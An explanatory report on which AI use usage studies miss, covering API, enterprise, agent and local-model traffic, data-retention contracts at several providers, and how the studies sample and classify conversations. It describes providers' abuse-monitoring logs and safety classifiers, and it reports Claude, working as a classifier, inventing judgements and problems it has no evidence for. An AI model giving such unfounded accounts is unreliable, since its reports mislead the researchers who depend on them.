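# AI use that usage studies cannot see: API, enterprise, agent and locally run models

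## What it means for AI use to be observed

Usage studies describe what people do with AI models, such as how often they ask for computer code or medical advice. Most published studies draw on conversations in consumer chat products, and the company that runs the product often picks the sample and does the counting. Much use happens outside those products. Software can send requests to a model through an API (application programming interface) without a chat window. An organisation that builds a model into its own product or work, and decides who may use it, is called the deployer. Some deployers run agents, which are models with tools for actions such as running code or sending email. Agents often take many steps without a person approving each one. Anyone can also download an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers that training produced) and run the model on suitable hardware.

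People sometimes say that no one can observe these kinds of AI use. Whether they are right depends on what counts as observing, which is easiest to work out by following a single request and seeing who handles it.

### The path of a request

For example, a claims clerk at an insurance company might use an in-house tool to summarise a claim and draft a reply. The insurer, called the deployer, bought access to the model through a cloud platform. A separate company, the model provider, runs the model and answers requests to it.

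When the clerk clicks the button, the insurer's app adds instructions that the clerk never sees to the claim file and sends everything as one request. The insurer can record the content, meaning the text and files that go to the model and the answer that comes back. It can also record the metadata, which is everything else about the request, including the account, the time, the model and the number of tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure and bill text). The insurer decides whether to keep any of this, and a provider's promise to delete data does not cover the insurer's copies. Some customers have a zero data retention (ZDR) contract, under which the provider does not store content after answering a request, apart from stated exceptions. Under Microsoft's guidance, such customers must still handle application logs, prompt traces, stored chat history and client-side copies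 themselves.

Whether a model's developer can see the clerk's text can depend on which cloud contract the insurer signed, even when the model is the same. If the insurer uses Anthropic's Claude models through Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic is the data processor, the party that handles the data on the customer's behalf, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. If it uses them through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, runs the model and is the data processor. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that the model's developer has no access to the accounts in which the model runs. For a few of the strongest Claude models, AWS holds prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and may review them, but under the rules in AWS's *Data retention*, Anthropic does not receive them.

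Suppose the request does reach a developer that runs its own model. The model needs the text in readable form in order to answer, so for the length of the request the provider's machines have all of the content, whatever the contract. A safety classifier, an automated system that labels a request or response as possibly harmful, can run over the text at the same moment. What stays behind afterwards varies. OpenAI distinguishes two stores of content:

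- The abuse monitoring log exists so that the company can find breaches of its usage rules. It may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs, by default for up to 30 days.
- Application state is whatever a feature has to save in order to work, such as a conversation that the app will resume or a file that it will reread. Some of it lasts an hour, some until the customer deletes it.

OpenAI has a separate category, system data, which covers account details, usage statistics and bills but no customer content. Contractors can also handle traffic. OpenAI uses Cloudflare, a network company, to decrypt traffic arriving at its American and European regional addresses.

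The answer then goes back to the clerk, who edits the draft, and the insurer sends a letter refusing the claim. Effects like this are often what an outsider would most want to know about, but the model provider usually has no record of them. It has a draft refusal, but it can't tell whether anyone sent it or what happened to the policyholder. Agents complicate this somewhat, because the result of a tool call (a model's request that software carry out an action) often comes back to the model as new input. Even then, the stored copy may be elsewhere. With Anthropic's computer-use tool, screenshots go to the model, but they are stored in the customer's environment and not by Anthropic. OpenAI warns that anything an agent sends to a third party's tool server is subject to that third party's retention rules.

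### A relation between a party, an aspect and a period

Observation is better treated as a relation between a party, an aspect of the use, and a period of time. Whether a use is observed can be answered only once all three are specified. A party observes an aspect of a use during a period if, throughout that period, it could learn that aspect from what it holds or handles, without needing anyone else's permission. The insurer observes the content of the clerk's request for as long as it keeps its logs. A provider under a ZDR contract observes the same content while it handles the request, and the token count for as long as it keeps the bill.

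Three awkward cases put some strain on the definition.

In the first case, a log exists but only the customer has the key. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews an arrangement in which content either stays on infrastructure that the customer controls or sits on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI's automated systems analyse the content, and its staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. The customer observes the content and OpenAI's staff don't, but the software is harder to classify because it has to work on readable text. It seems sensible to say that OpenAI observes whichever aspects it has built that software to report. This matters for research because a system that reports suspected cyberattacks doesn't show how many requests concerned tax returns, even though the text needed to count them still exists. A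 similar design, in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, sends the flags to the customer's own staff. OpenAI warns users of its key management service that if they withdraw their keys altogether, the stored text becomes permanently inaccessible, so nobody can observe it even though it is still on a disk.

A classifier flag can also be stored without its text. Under ZDR contracts, Anthropic generally does not store inputs or outputs, but it does keep the results of its safety classifiers. For ordinary business accounts, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives limits of two years for flagged content and seven years for the classification scores. In the years between, the company may still know that a classifier flagged something on an account, and it can count such events. It can't check which of them were false alarms, so the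 count is hard to interpret.

OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* shows how sparse such a record can be. An alert consists of little more than identifying numbers, a time, the model's name and a broad category such as "potentially unintended data access". For ZDR requests, the field for the reason is empty. The alert does include the request's own number, so a customer who kept logs could look up what happened.

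Stored conversations may go unread. Since June 2026 Anthropic has required 30 days of retention for its most capable models, which it groups as Covered Models. By default none of its staff can read the stored conversations, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. A small set of approved reviewers can open them only by a controlled route, for example after an automated system has flagged something. "Anthropic observes this content" is too coarse a description, because its classifiers can reach all of the text for 30 days, its reviewers can reach the flagged part, and staff who study usage patterns may be able to reach none of it. The definition of observed use therefore has to specify the party as narrowly as the access rules do.

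Under the definition, a log that someone is free to open counts as observed even if they never open it. This makes the definition suitable for deciding what a study could have included, but not for deciding whether anyone noticed a crime, since that also depends on whether somebody looked.

### Four ways for use to escape a study

A study may miss a piece of AI use because no record ever existed. OpenAI's audio transcription API, for instance, keeps neither an abuse monitoring log nor application state. The search company DuckDuckGo runs a chat service that passes requests on to other companies' models. It anonymises the requests it sends to one host, Tinfoil, which processes them in protected hardware that prevents even Tinfoil from reading them. There is also mostly no record of what people do with an answer after they read it. A later change of policy cannot recover this information, so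 a researcher would have to ask the users or estimate it from other evidence.

Other records are kept only temporarily. Most text that passes through a default API account is deleted, usually within a month, so researchers have to study it before then or persuade someone to keep it longer. Courts can also extend retention. During the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI, the company had to explain to its customers how a court order affected data it would otherwise have deleted.

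A third kind of gap occurs when every piece of the record survives but different parties hold the pieces and nobody combines them. The insurer knows the clerk's name and has the letter. The provider has a classifier result and a request number. Together these records would show everything that happened, but no one has a reason to combine them. Records can also be split inside one company when a person spreads a task over several accounts. OpenAI concedes that harmful intentions often become clear only when someone views several interactions together.

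Finally, a party may hold a complete record but not share it. Examples include the insurer's own logs and the text that AWS holds and Anthropic never receives. Studying these records would require permission but no new technology.

A request can move from one condition to another. The insurer might keep the clerk's text on its servers for a month without sharing it, then delete it in a routine purge, after which it is too late to ask for it.

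### The same coding job by four routes

A programmer who wants a model to repair a crashing script could use a consumer chat plan, a default API account, an API account with a zero-data-retention (ZDR) contract, or an open-weight model on their own laptop.

The first three rows of the table apply Anthropic's rules to a model that Anthropic's *Covered Models* does not list. On the two API routes, the programmer uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs on the user's machine. The laptop route uses Ollama, a program for running open-weight models locally. All settings are at their defaults, no classifier flags anything, and the programmer deletes nothing by hand.

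| Route | Company's side, same day | Company's side, day 31 | Programmer's side, same day | Programmer's side, day 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat plan | Full chat, account and usage data | Full chat, account and usage data | Chat history in the account; repaired script | Chat history in the account; repaired script |
| Default API account | Full text, account and usage data | Account and usage data | Full transcript on disk; repaired script | Repaired script |
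| ZDR account | Classifier results, account and usage data; no text once the answer has gone out | Classifier results, account and usage data | Full transcript on disk; repaired script | Repaired script |
| Open-weight model on a laptop | No text; at most basic account data and limited usage metadata | The same | Whatever history the software saved; repaired script | The same |

The consumer row differs from the others because chats there stay until the user deletes them, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. If the user allows training on them, the company may hold a de-identified copy for up to five years. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* describes much the same rule for saved chats. Consumer chat is the only route by which a company still has the programmer's words on day 31, which partly explains why usage studies focus on it.

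The default API account and the ZDR account differ a good deal on the day and hardly at all a month later. Someone who arrives on day 31 hoping to read what the programmer asked finds no text at the provider either way. (Had a classifier flagged the session, Anthropic might have kept the inputs and outputs for up to two years, even under ZDR.)

Many people probably don't know that Claude Code also keeps a copy on the programmer's own computer. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, it stores an unencrypted transcript of each session on the user's disk and deletes it after 30 days unless the user changes the setting. The ZDR contract governs the provider's servers, so the transcript exists even under that contract, and for a month it is the fullest record of the job. The developer Willison (2025) found that he had 379 megabytes of these logs. He called the automatic deletion "nasty" and explained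 how to delay it for 274 years. If the programmer has an employer, the employer may also observe the use, because Anthropic says administrators can have Claude Code send usage data to their own collector.

When the model runs on the laptop, Ollama has almost no record of the job. It does not see prompts or data, and its *Privacy Policy* (2026) limits collection to basic account information and some usage metadata, without any prompt or response text. The repaired script still exists on day 31 whichever route the job took, and on the two API routes it outlasts every copy of the conversation. If the programmer publishes the script, anyone can see the result of the job, but probably not that a model helped produce it.

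The claim that no one can observe this use is literally false in all four rows. On the day of the job, somebody can always read at least part of what happened, even if only the programmer. The claim comes closest to being true when both the code editor's company and the model provider keep nothing. Zed's *AI Privacy* states that the code editor retains no prompts or code by default and that its agreements with model providers also require zero retention, with exceptions such as Anthropic's Covered Models. In that case, neither company has the text an hour after the job, but the programmer still has the code, and the provider's machines had the whole request in readable form while they answered it.

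Most AI use outside consumer chat is probably visible to somebody, but often to a party with no plan to publish anything, and often for only a few weeks.

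## What usage studies sample and how much they leave out

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each used a model to classify a large sample of conversations and published the totals. Outside groups have pooled smaller sets of chats from people who agreed to share them. How much of AI use these studies cover depends on the sampling frame, the set of cases from which a study could have drawn its sample. Cases outside the frame can't appear in the results, however large the sample is.

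### The main studies

OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (September 2025) covers consumer accounts. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* notes that OpenAI's study leaves out business and education accounts, under-18s, and anyone who uses ChatGPT without logging in. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) puts OpenAI's sample at about a million conversations, compared with about 200,000 in Microsoft's study of its Copilot assistant.

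For the first edition of its Anthropic Economic Index series, Anthropic took about a million conversations from a single week and kept only those about work, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). That September, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) added a sample from the API. Anthropic repeated the exercise in January with new questions about how hard and how successful each task was (Anthropic, 2026), and again in March (Anthropic, 2026). The June edition replaced one-week samples with continuous sampling. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups used the company's data to study their own questions.

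Two other projects don't depend on a model developer's own logs. OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, analysed 100 trillion tokens of its traffic in a 2025 study with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* describes the AI Observatory, which pools conversations that users agreed to share in earlier research.

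| Study | Sampling frame | Size | Method | Left out, or not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How People Use ChatGPT*, September 2025 | Consumer ChatGPT accounts | About 1 million conversations | OpenAI's models sort messages by topic, intent and job task | Under-18s, logged-out users, business and education accounts; ZDR and cloud traffic fall outside the frame |
| Appel and colleagues, September 2025 | Free and Pro chats; API customers with about half of Anthropic's direct API use | 1 million of each, August 2025 | Claude sorts records into job tasks and clusters | Chats flagged as possible violations; enterprise chat plans; cloud platforms. ZDR not mentioned |
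| Anthropic, January 2026 | Free, Pro and Max chats; direct API | 1 million of each, November 2025 | The same, plus ratings of difficulty, autonomy and success | Enterprise chat plans; cloud platforms. Sampling note silent on ZDR |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Claude.ai chats; direct API | 1 million of each, February 2026 | The same | Cloud platforms. Main text silent on ZDR and enterprise plans |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Chat, agent products, direct API | Continuous sample, no total in the main text | Adds a classifier for outputs and a survey of about 9,700 users | Cloud platforms. Main text silent on ZDR and enterprise plans |
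| Anthropic's pilot, August 2026 | Free, Pro and Max users | About 250,000 conversations for each of three groups | Outside researchers write the questions, Claude answers them | Team, Enterprise and all API customers, so also ZDR and cloud traffic |
| OpenRouter, 2025 | Requests sent through OpenRouter | 100 trillion tokens | Metadata, with automatic topic labels for about 0.25% of prompts | Requests sent by any other route. No separate figure for ZDR |
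| AI Observatory, 2026 | Consenting users in seven existing datasets | 24,521 conversations, 5,000 users, 52 models, 2023–2025 | Pools and analyses the transcripts | Everyone outside the seven datasets. ZDR, enterprise and cloud use not stated |

The big studies have large enough samples to measure the use they cover very precisely. With a random sample of a million conversations, the 95% margin of error on a share near one half is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,000,000), or about 0.1 percentage points. Sampling another million conversations from the same pool would add no information about use outside it.

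The consumer studies contain no zero-data-retention (ZDR) traffic, because consumer accounts don't come with ZDR contracts. It is harder to tell whether Anthropic's API samples include any. Appel and colleagues drew their records from a pool of customers who accounted for roughly half of direct API use. They don't explain how they chose the pool or mention ZDR, though they do write that the analysis is consistent with the company's contracts. Customers whose contracts rule out stored text are obvious ones to leave out, so ZDR accounts probably make up some of the missing half, but how much is unknown. In January Anthropic described its API sample only as a million transcripts from its direct traffic, so a reader can't tell whether the same customers were still missing.

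Requests sent through cloud platforms are more clearly left out. Anthropic defines its first-party API as traffic that reaches the models directly through the company, which excludes requests sent through Amazon Bedrock, like the insurance clerk's. The January report calls the API sample "enterprise data" because most of it comes from businesses, but an employee who chats with Claude on a company's Enterprise plan is in neither sample.

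Later studies have mostly sampled consumers. A November 2026 study of how scientists use Claude drew on 207,049 consumer sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. Anthropic says its automated interviewer, which asks users about their work, also isn't available to Claude for Work or API customers.

The chat sample in the September 2025 report excluded every conversation that Anthropic's systems had flagged as a possible violation, so it can't show how common detected misuse was. Some abuse still got into the sample. Utah had the second-highest use per person in the United States, and the researchers found that a notable fraction of the state's traffic appeared to be coordinated abuse, though they checked that it wasn't driving their results. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that recent company usage reports don't mention erotic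 or pornographic content, and takes this as a sign that the companies leave some behaviour out of their public accounts.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), whose paper *How People Use ChatGPT* has the same title as the OpenAI study, object that companies release only summary statistics that nobody else can re-analyse. That is slightly unfair to Anthropic, which publishes its task-level counts for both chat and API traffic. Economists can rework those counts, but they can't reclassify the underlying conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected their own conversation-level data from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found that personal use made up 55–64% of conversations in each country, with coursework about as common as work.

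Independent datasets also sample only some users, and their skew can be hard to describe. The Allen Institute for AI built WildChat, a public dataset, by offering free chatbots to people who agreed to the release of their chats. *AI Fiction in the Wild* suggests that WildChat's users are more technical than average, because the chatbots were hosted on a site for sharing machine-learning models. Anthropic found that the dataset leans towards casual and creative use. Both could be true, but either way WildChat is unlikely to include AI use by business software, such as a company's claims-processing system.

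### How a model reads a million conversations

No employee reads the sampled conversations. Anthropic built a tool to make this possible, originally called Clio and now Anthropic Insights, which it likens to Google Trends. *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains how the tool works.

1. Software draws a random sample of conversations from a set period, and the cover-letter chat happens to be in it.
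2. Claude reads each conversation and answers a fixed list of questions that the researchers wrote. To "what task is the user working on?" it might answer "shortening a cover letter for a nursing job". Some questions need no model, such as how many messages the user sent.
3. Where a question has a fixed set of possible answers, the software counts them, and that part of the analysis is finished.
4. Where the answers are open-ended, the software converts each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together. An algorithm named K-means then sorts them into a chosen number of groups. It sets down that many centres, assigns every answer to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
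5. Claude writes a name and a short description for each group. The cover letter might end up under "help write and improve cover letters for job applications", which in turn belongs to a broader cluster about job applications in general.
6. The system drops clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts. In the September 2025 report, a cluster of requests needed at least 500 conversations from 250 accounts.

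The researchers receive the descriptions and the counts. The Economic Index also uses Claude to match each record to a task in O*NET, a US government catalogue of what people do in each occupation.

The minimum cluster sizes protect privacy, but they also hide rare behaviour. Under the September 2025 rules, a use shared by only 200 accounts can't form its own cluster and can appear only within a broader category, if at all. Anthropic tested the privacy protection by giving the published clusters from its pilot to a team at Imperial College London, with two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits. The team couldn't identify any user, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description had kept some of the tool's distinctive wording.

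Accuracy is a weaker point, because the data are Claude's own answers about the conversations. If a question demands a judgement about every conversation, Claude will supply one, even without good evidence. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, a question asks about users' attitudes to running, and Claude might conclude from a request for book recommendations that the user prefers to sit still. Similarly, when asked what went wrong in a conversation where nothing did, Claude will name a problem. The instructions for naming clusters also encourage Claude to be explicit about harm, so it can label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic therefore advises against using cluster names and sizes to measure how common a harm is, and recommends questions with a fixed set of answers for any estimate of prevalence.

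When the company checked the original system by hand, about 3% of conversations weren't clearly described by their cluster. That figure applies only to topics, because the company did not validate judgements about the model's behaviour or the user's emotions. About one Claude.ai conversation in ten covers several topics but still goes into a single cluster, and two runs on the same data produce different clusters.

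Mistakes like these are hard to catch because nobody can read the transcripts. In the pilot, the outside researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations. Some questions that had worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic withdrew one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected that the wording had spoiled the results. It also altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of clusters in each study because their descriptions would have shown how users got around its safeguards.

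The choice of classifier also affects the results. Appel and colleagues ran two versions of Claude over the same August 2025 chats. The newer version labelled 49% of them as automated and the older one 45%. Three months later, using a third version, Anthropic reported that automation in chat had fallen by four points to 45%. Users may well have changed their habits, as the company believes, but the drop is no larger than the difference between the first two versions' results on the same chats.

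A model's labels can be checked better where software automatically records what happened. In a study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic compared a model's labels for each transcript with such records. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did show changed lines. There is no equivalent record of whether a user received good medical advice.

### Chat and the API, side by side

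Only Anthropic's reports measure consumer chat and API traffic with the same method. They divide use into automation and augmentation. In automation, the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth or only feeds back results. In augmentation, the user learns, revises or checks work together with the model. In August 2025, 77% of API records showed automation and 12% showed augmentation, while in the chat product each made up about 50%.

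The November 2025 samples also differ in what people used the model for and how often it succeeded. About 74% of API records concerned work, compared with 46% of chats. Teaching and coursework tasks made up 16% of chat use but only 4% of API use, while office administration was nearly twice as common on the API. Claude rated its own work as successful in 67% of chats and 49% of API records. Someone who saw only the chat figures would have a poor idea of what the API is used for and would probably overestimate the model's success there.

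Some of the gap comes from how Anthropic divides the two samples into records. A chat record is a whole conversation, while an API record is one prompt and its response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, because nothing links an API request to earlier ones. If a writer revises a blog post with the model over thirteen rounds, the chat sample would contain one conversation that is plainly a collaboration. The API sample would contain thirteen records, and several of them ("make the second paragraph shorter") might look like simple delegation. Anthropic accepts that part of the difference reflects the form of the data. It suggests that chats succeed more often because users can correct the model as they go. That is plausible, but an API record from the middle of a job may also look unfinished because the rest of the job is missing.

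In the March 2026 report, Anthropic found that automation on the API had fallen sharply from the earlier 77% by February, while augmentation had risen only slightly. This can happen if more records fell into neither class, as 11% had in August. Over the same period, Claude Code came to make up a large share of the sampled API traffic. It splits a coding job into many small calls, which the classifier labels as distinct tasks. It's therefore difficult to tell how much of the change came from businesses using the API differently and how much from the sample containing more pieces of agent work.

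By June, Anthropic had concluded that "chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people are using AI," and it began to report Claude Code separately from chat and from Cowork, its agent for general office work. For nearly every kind of output, users gave the model more freedom in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork. The average difference was 0.37 points on a five-point scale, and about two thirds of it came from people delegating more of the same task. The difference was clearest for blog posts. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced one took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. Stronger models explain only part of the difference, since a gap of 0.26 points remained among sessions that used Sonnet, a mid-range model.

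Usage differs by product even within one profession. In the November study of scientists, data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of Claude Code sessions, EconoTimes reported.

### One question and one agent job

The share of AI use these studies miss depends on what one counts. OpenAI's researchers faced a mild form of this problem with chat. One of them explains in *ChatGPT really does offer mundane* that a whole conversation gives more context than a single message, but many people keep one endless conversation that jumps from topic to topic. The choice of what to count matters far more with agents.

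Suppose one person asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg, and another tells a coding agent to find and fix a fault in a company's billing software. The egg question is 200 tokens, including the product's own instructions, and the reply is 400. The coding agent works unattended, making 300 calls to the model and taking 250 actions, such as opening files and running tests. The model retains nothing between calls, so each call has to include the instructions and much of what has happened so far. If each call averages 20,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, the job uses 6.15 million tokens. The prices below assume $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, without the discounts that providers give for repeated input.

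| Unit | Chat question | Agent job | Chat question's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Messages typed by a person | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Model calls | 1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Tokens | 600 | 6,150,000 | 0.01% |
| Money | $0.007 | $20.25 | 0.03% |
| Actions taken with tools | 0 | 250 | 0% |

Suppose one person asks a chatbot a question about eggs, and another has an agent do a repair that uses more than 10,000 times as many tokens. A study that includes the chat but not the repair misses half of the people and 99.99% of the tokens.

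Published studies differ in which of these units they use. The agent job would be one session in Anthropic's June data on Claude Code, but could be up to 300 records in an API sample of the earlier kind. In OpenRouter's study, it would count as much as all 10,000 egg questions together.

The best unit for measuring AI use depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how many people ask a chatbot for medical advice should count people. A regulator worried about agents that delete files should count actions, which rightly leaves out questions that a chatbot only answers. Tokens are a fair guide to computing cost but a poor measure of importance, because an agent that rereads the same file 200 times adds to the count without doing anything new. Use can also be measured in hours. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026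 interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour its employees worked.

### A rough size for the unseen part

The Economic Index can't show how large API use is compared with chat, because its one-week editions sampled a million records from each regardless of actual volume. For OpenAI, two figures from 2025 allow a crude comparison. Consumers were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, and the company said at its October developer conference that its API was handling 6 billion tokens a minute, or about 8.6 trillion a day.

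Comparing API use with consumer chat requires a guess at how many tokens go with each chat message. If the message, the reply and any earlier conversation the model rereads total 1,000 tokens, consumer chat amounts to 2.5 trillion tokens a day. The API then accounts for 78% of the combined total, and *How People Use ChatGPT* covers none of that API use. The API share would be 87% at 500 tokens per message and 54% at 3,000. The study therefore probably left out between half and seven eighths of these tokens, even before counting business chat plans, other companies' clouds or models that people run themselves.

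Consumer ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, far more than the number of people who write software that calls an API. But that comparison leaves out everyone who uses a product built on the API, often without knowing which model the product uses. OpenAI has no direct way to count these users.

The token estimate is more likely to be too low for 2026 than too high. In March Anthropic described coding work as moving from its chat product to the API, and each agent job uses so many tokens that even a modest number of jobs matters. At the rate in the example, about 400,000 jobs a day would use as many tokens as all those ChatGPT messages. The six-to-one ratio of agent hours also suggests that the estimate is too low, although Wilmers and colleagues describe Anthropic as being at the frontier of adoption, and few employers can resemble it yet.

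Anthropic's own API samples cover more AI use than a consumer-only study, but may still leave out a large share. If Anthropic's traffic were split between chat and direct API in the same proportions as OpenAI's, which is only an assumption, a sampling frame that included half of API customers' use would miss about 39% of the combined tokens. It would also miss traffic through cloud platforms and enterprise chat plans.

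Revenue by channel must be converted before it can substitute for token counts, because API customers pay for each token while subscribers pay a flat fee. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and asks 30 simple questions a day, such as how to boil an egg, uses about 540,000 tokens a month. The billing repair, done through the API, costs roughly the same but uses eleven times as many tokens. If a company earned equal amounts from customers like these two, the API would account for about 92% of the tokens but only half of the revenue. Free users have the opposite effect, because they use tokens and pay nothing.

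## Zero data retention: what is deleted and what is kept

Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) contracts are probably among those missing from Anthropic's 2025 API sample. Despite the name, every provider keeps some data about these customers, and the exceptions differ a good deal between companies.

Anthropic defines ZDR as not storing prompts or responses "at rest after the API response is returned". Data at rest is held in lasting storage, such as a disk, and not just in a machine's working memory. The promise therefore covers content but not metadata, and it applies once the response has been returned.

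### Promises that sound like ZDR

AI companies make several other promises about data that customers can easily mistake for ZDR. Suppose the insurance clerk's claim file goes to a provider that has made only one of the promises below.

| Promise | What the provider undertakes | Is the claim file still there the next morning? |
|---|---|---|
| No training | Not to train models on customer data | Yes, in the abuse monitoring log |
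| Encryption | To scramble whatever it stores | Yes, in scrambled form |
| Regional storage | To keep stored content in a chosen region | Yes, inside that region |
| Deletion by the user | To remove content when someone asks | Yes, unless someone has asked |
| ZDR | Not to store content once it has answered | No, apart from the exceptions |

The most common promise is not to train on customer data. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, and this includes customers whose text it stores for a month. Deletion by the user can also take longer than it appears to. When a consumer deletes a Claude chat, it disappears from the chat history at once, but Anthropic may take up to 30 days to delete it from its back-end systems.

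Regional storage and ZDR are separate promises, but an OpenAI customer who wants storage outside the United States must first get approval for one of the company's abuse monitoring controls. In most regions, this means ZDR or a similar arrangement called Modified Abuse Monitoring. An Indian company that only wants to keep its data in India therefore also keeps its text out of the abuse monitoring logs. A study based on those logs would probably overrepresent American customers for this reason alone.

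### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI keeps text in its abuse monitoring log for 30 days by default, but may keep it longer if the law requires it or if the company needs the text to protect someone from harm. Approved customers can choose between two ways of keeping their content out of the log, and can apply their choice to the whole organisation or to single projects.

Modified Abuse Monitoring removes content from the log but doesn't affect application state, so features that save conversations or files still save them. ZDR also overrides "store", a setting that tells OpenAI to save a response, and treats it as off even if the customer's code turns it on. In the Responses API, one of OpenAI's interfaces for generating text, the setting is normally on by default, and saved responses are kept for at least 30 days. If programmers at a law firm with Modified Abuse Monitoring forget to turn it off, the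 firm's legal drafts will stay on OpenAI's servers for that long.

ZDR does not extend to every endpoint (an address in the API that offers one function). The ones that can't have it include:

- agents, assistants and saved conversations;
- uploaded files and vector stores, which are searchable collections of documents;
- batches, which are large jobs that run later;
- fine-tuning, meaning further training of a model on the customer's own examples, and evaluations.

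These endpoints are ineligible for mostly practical reasons. OpenAI has to store a batch of requests, for example, until it runs them. But the endpoints still work when ZDR is on, and most of them store data until the customer deletes it, so a company with a ZDR contract can still have several years of documents on OpenAI's servers. Ordinary text generation, transcription and live voice sessions are eligible. With text generation, though, OpenAI may cache the numbers a model calculated from a prompt, in encrypted form, for up to 24 hours to save computing.

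Images are an exception to zero data retention under every contract. OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material as they arrive. If the classifier detects a possible case, the company keeps the image and a person reviews it. OpenAI says the law requires it to report apparent abuse material. If the classifier flags an innocent photograph by mistake, a reviewer could see it even though the customer had been promised that staff would see nothing.

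OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from particular customers for particular models, with advance written notice. It may then put the customer on Private Retention, which stores content in encrypted logs that staff can't read unless the law requires it. It may instead use Safety Retention if it considers this reasonably necessary "to investigate or prevent severe risk activity". It may then keep content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and its staff may read that content. Retention of all other content stays the same.

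Texts kept under Safety Retention could be valuable to an investigator, but they would be a badly biased sample for a usage study. They would come only from customers OpenAI already had some concern about, and only from requests that a classifier had selected.

### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic describes its default retention in two ways. According to its help page for business customers, it automatically deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. According to its developer documentation, conversation content is "not retained by default", except for the Covered Models, which require 30 days of retention. Both can be true if Anthropic deletes most text well before 30 days. An outsider can't tell whether it does, so it seems safer to treat 30 days as the upper bound.

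Anthropic grants ZDR to one organisation account at a time, so a company with several accounts has to request it for each. The contract doesn't cover the web console where developers try out prompts, Anthropic's hosted agents, the chat interfaces of its Team and Enterprise plans, or Claude for Excel. A bank might have ZDR for its programmers' API keys while Anthropic stores its analysts' chats. Anthropic offers ZDR separately for Claude Code on Enterprise plans, but administrators can't switch it on themselves.

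Several API features also fall outside the contract. Anthropic keeps batches for 29 days, data from its code execution tool for up to 30 days, and files until the customer deletes them or they expire. A ZDR customer who uses one of these features gets no error message, because Anthropic treats the request as a choice to step outside the arrangement for that data. The customer might therefore not notice for months that the data is being kept. However, calling Claude Fable 5, a Covered Model, from an account without retention returns an error.

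Anthropic and OpenAI both offer zero data retention (ZDR) contracts, which differ most in how they treat flagged text. Anthropic may keep flagged text even under ZDR. Under ordinary ZDR, OpenAI stores flagged content only when the flag concerns a suspect image.

### Amazon, Google and Microsoft

On Amazon Bedrock, the customer chooses a retention mode, and each model requires a minimum mode. AWS ranks the modes from strictest to loosest.

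| Mode | What it permits |
|---|---|
| none | AWS writes no request or response to lasting storage |
| default | The model's own policy applies, and AWS may keep text to detect abuse |
| aws_review | AWS may also have people review the text, for models whose developer requires it |
| provider_data_share | An older mode that now has the same effect as aws_review |

A fifth value is "inherit". Bedrock checks the project's setting, then the account's setting for that region, then the model's default, and uses the first that isn't "inherit".

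For example, the insurer could set its account to "none" and its fraud team's project to "aws_review". The fraud team can then use Claude Fable 5, and AWS keeps the team's text for up to 30 days. Anyone else at the insurer who tries the same model gets an error. If the fraud team switches to Claude Opus 4.8, which permits "none", AWS keeps nothing, even though the project's setting allows retention. The mode sets the most retention the customer will accept, and the model determines how much AWS keeps within that limit.

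Retention rules differ by model even within Bedrock. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, traffic on OpenAI's proprietary models can be kept for up to 30 days if classifiers flag it, while all traffic on Fable 5 can be kept for up to 30 days. Customers in Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme have zero data retention on Fable 5 until the end of 2026.

These rules change quickly. In June 2026, AWS passed Fable 5 prompts and outputs to Anthropic under "provider_data_share", but it no longer does so. Anyone trying to find out what happened to a particular request needs the documentation from the month of the request.

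Google's rules depend on the model and the customer's contract. Google may log prompts to its ordinary models when a classifier detects something suspicious, and it keeps them for up to 90 days. Customers who have a Google Cloud Master Agreement instead of the standard online terms are exempt by default. Google logs all prompts and responses for other companies' strongest models, which it calls "Advanced AI", and keeps them for up to 30 days. These models include Claude Fable and several GPT models, and an exemption needs the approval of the model's developer.

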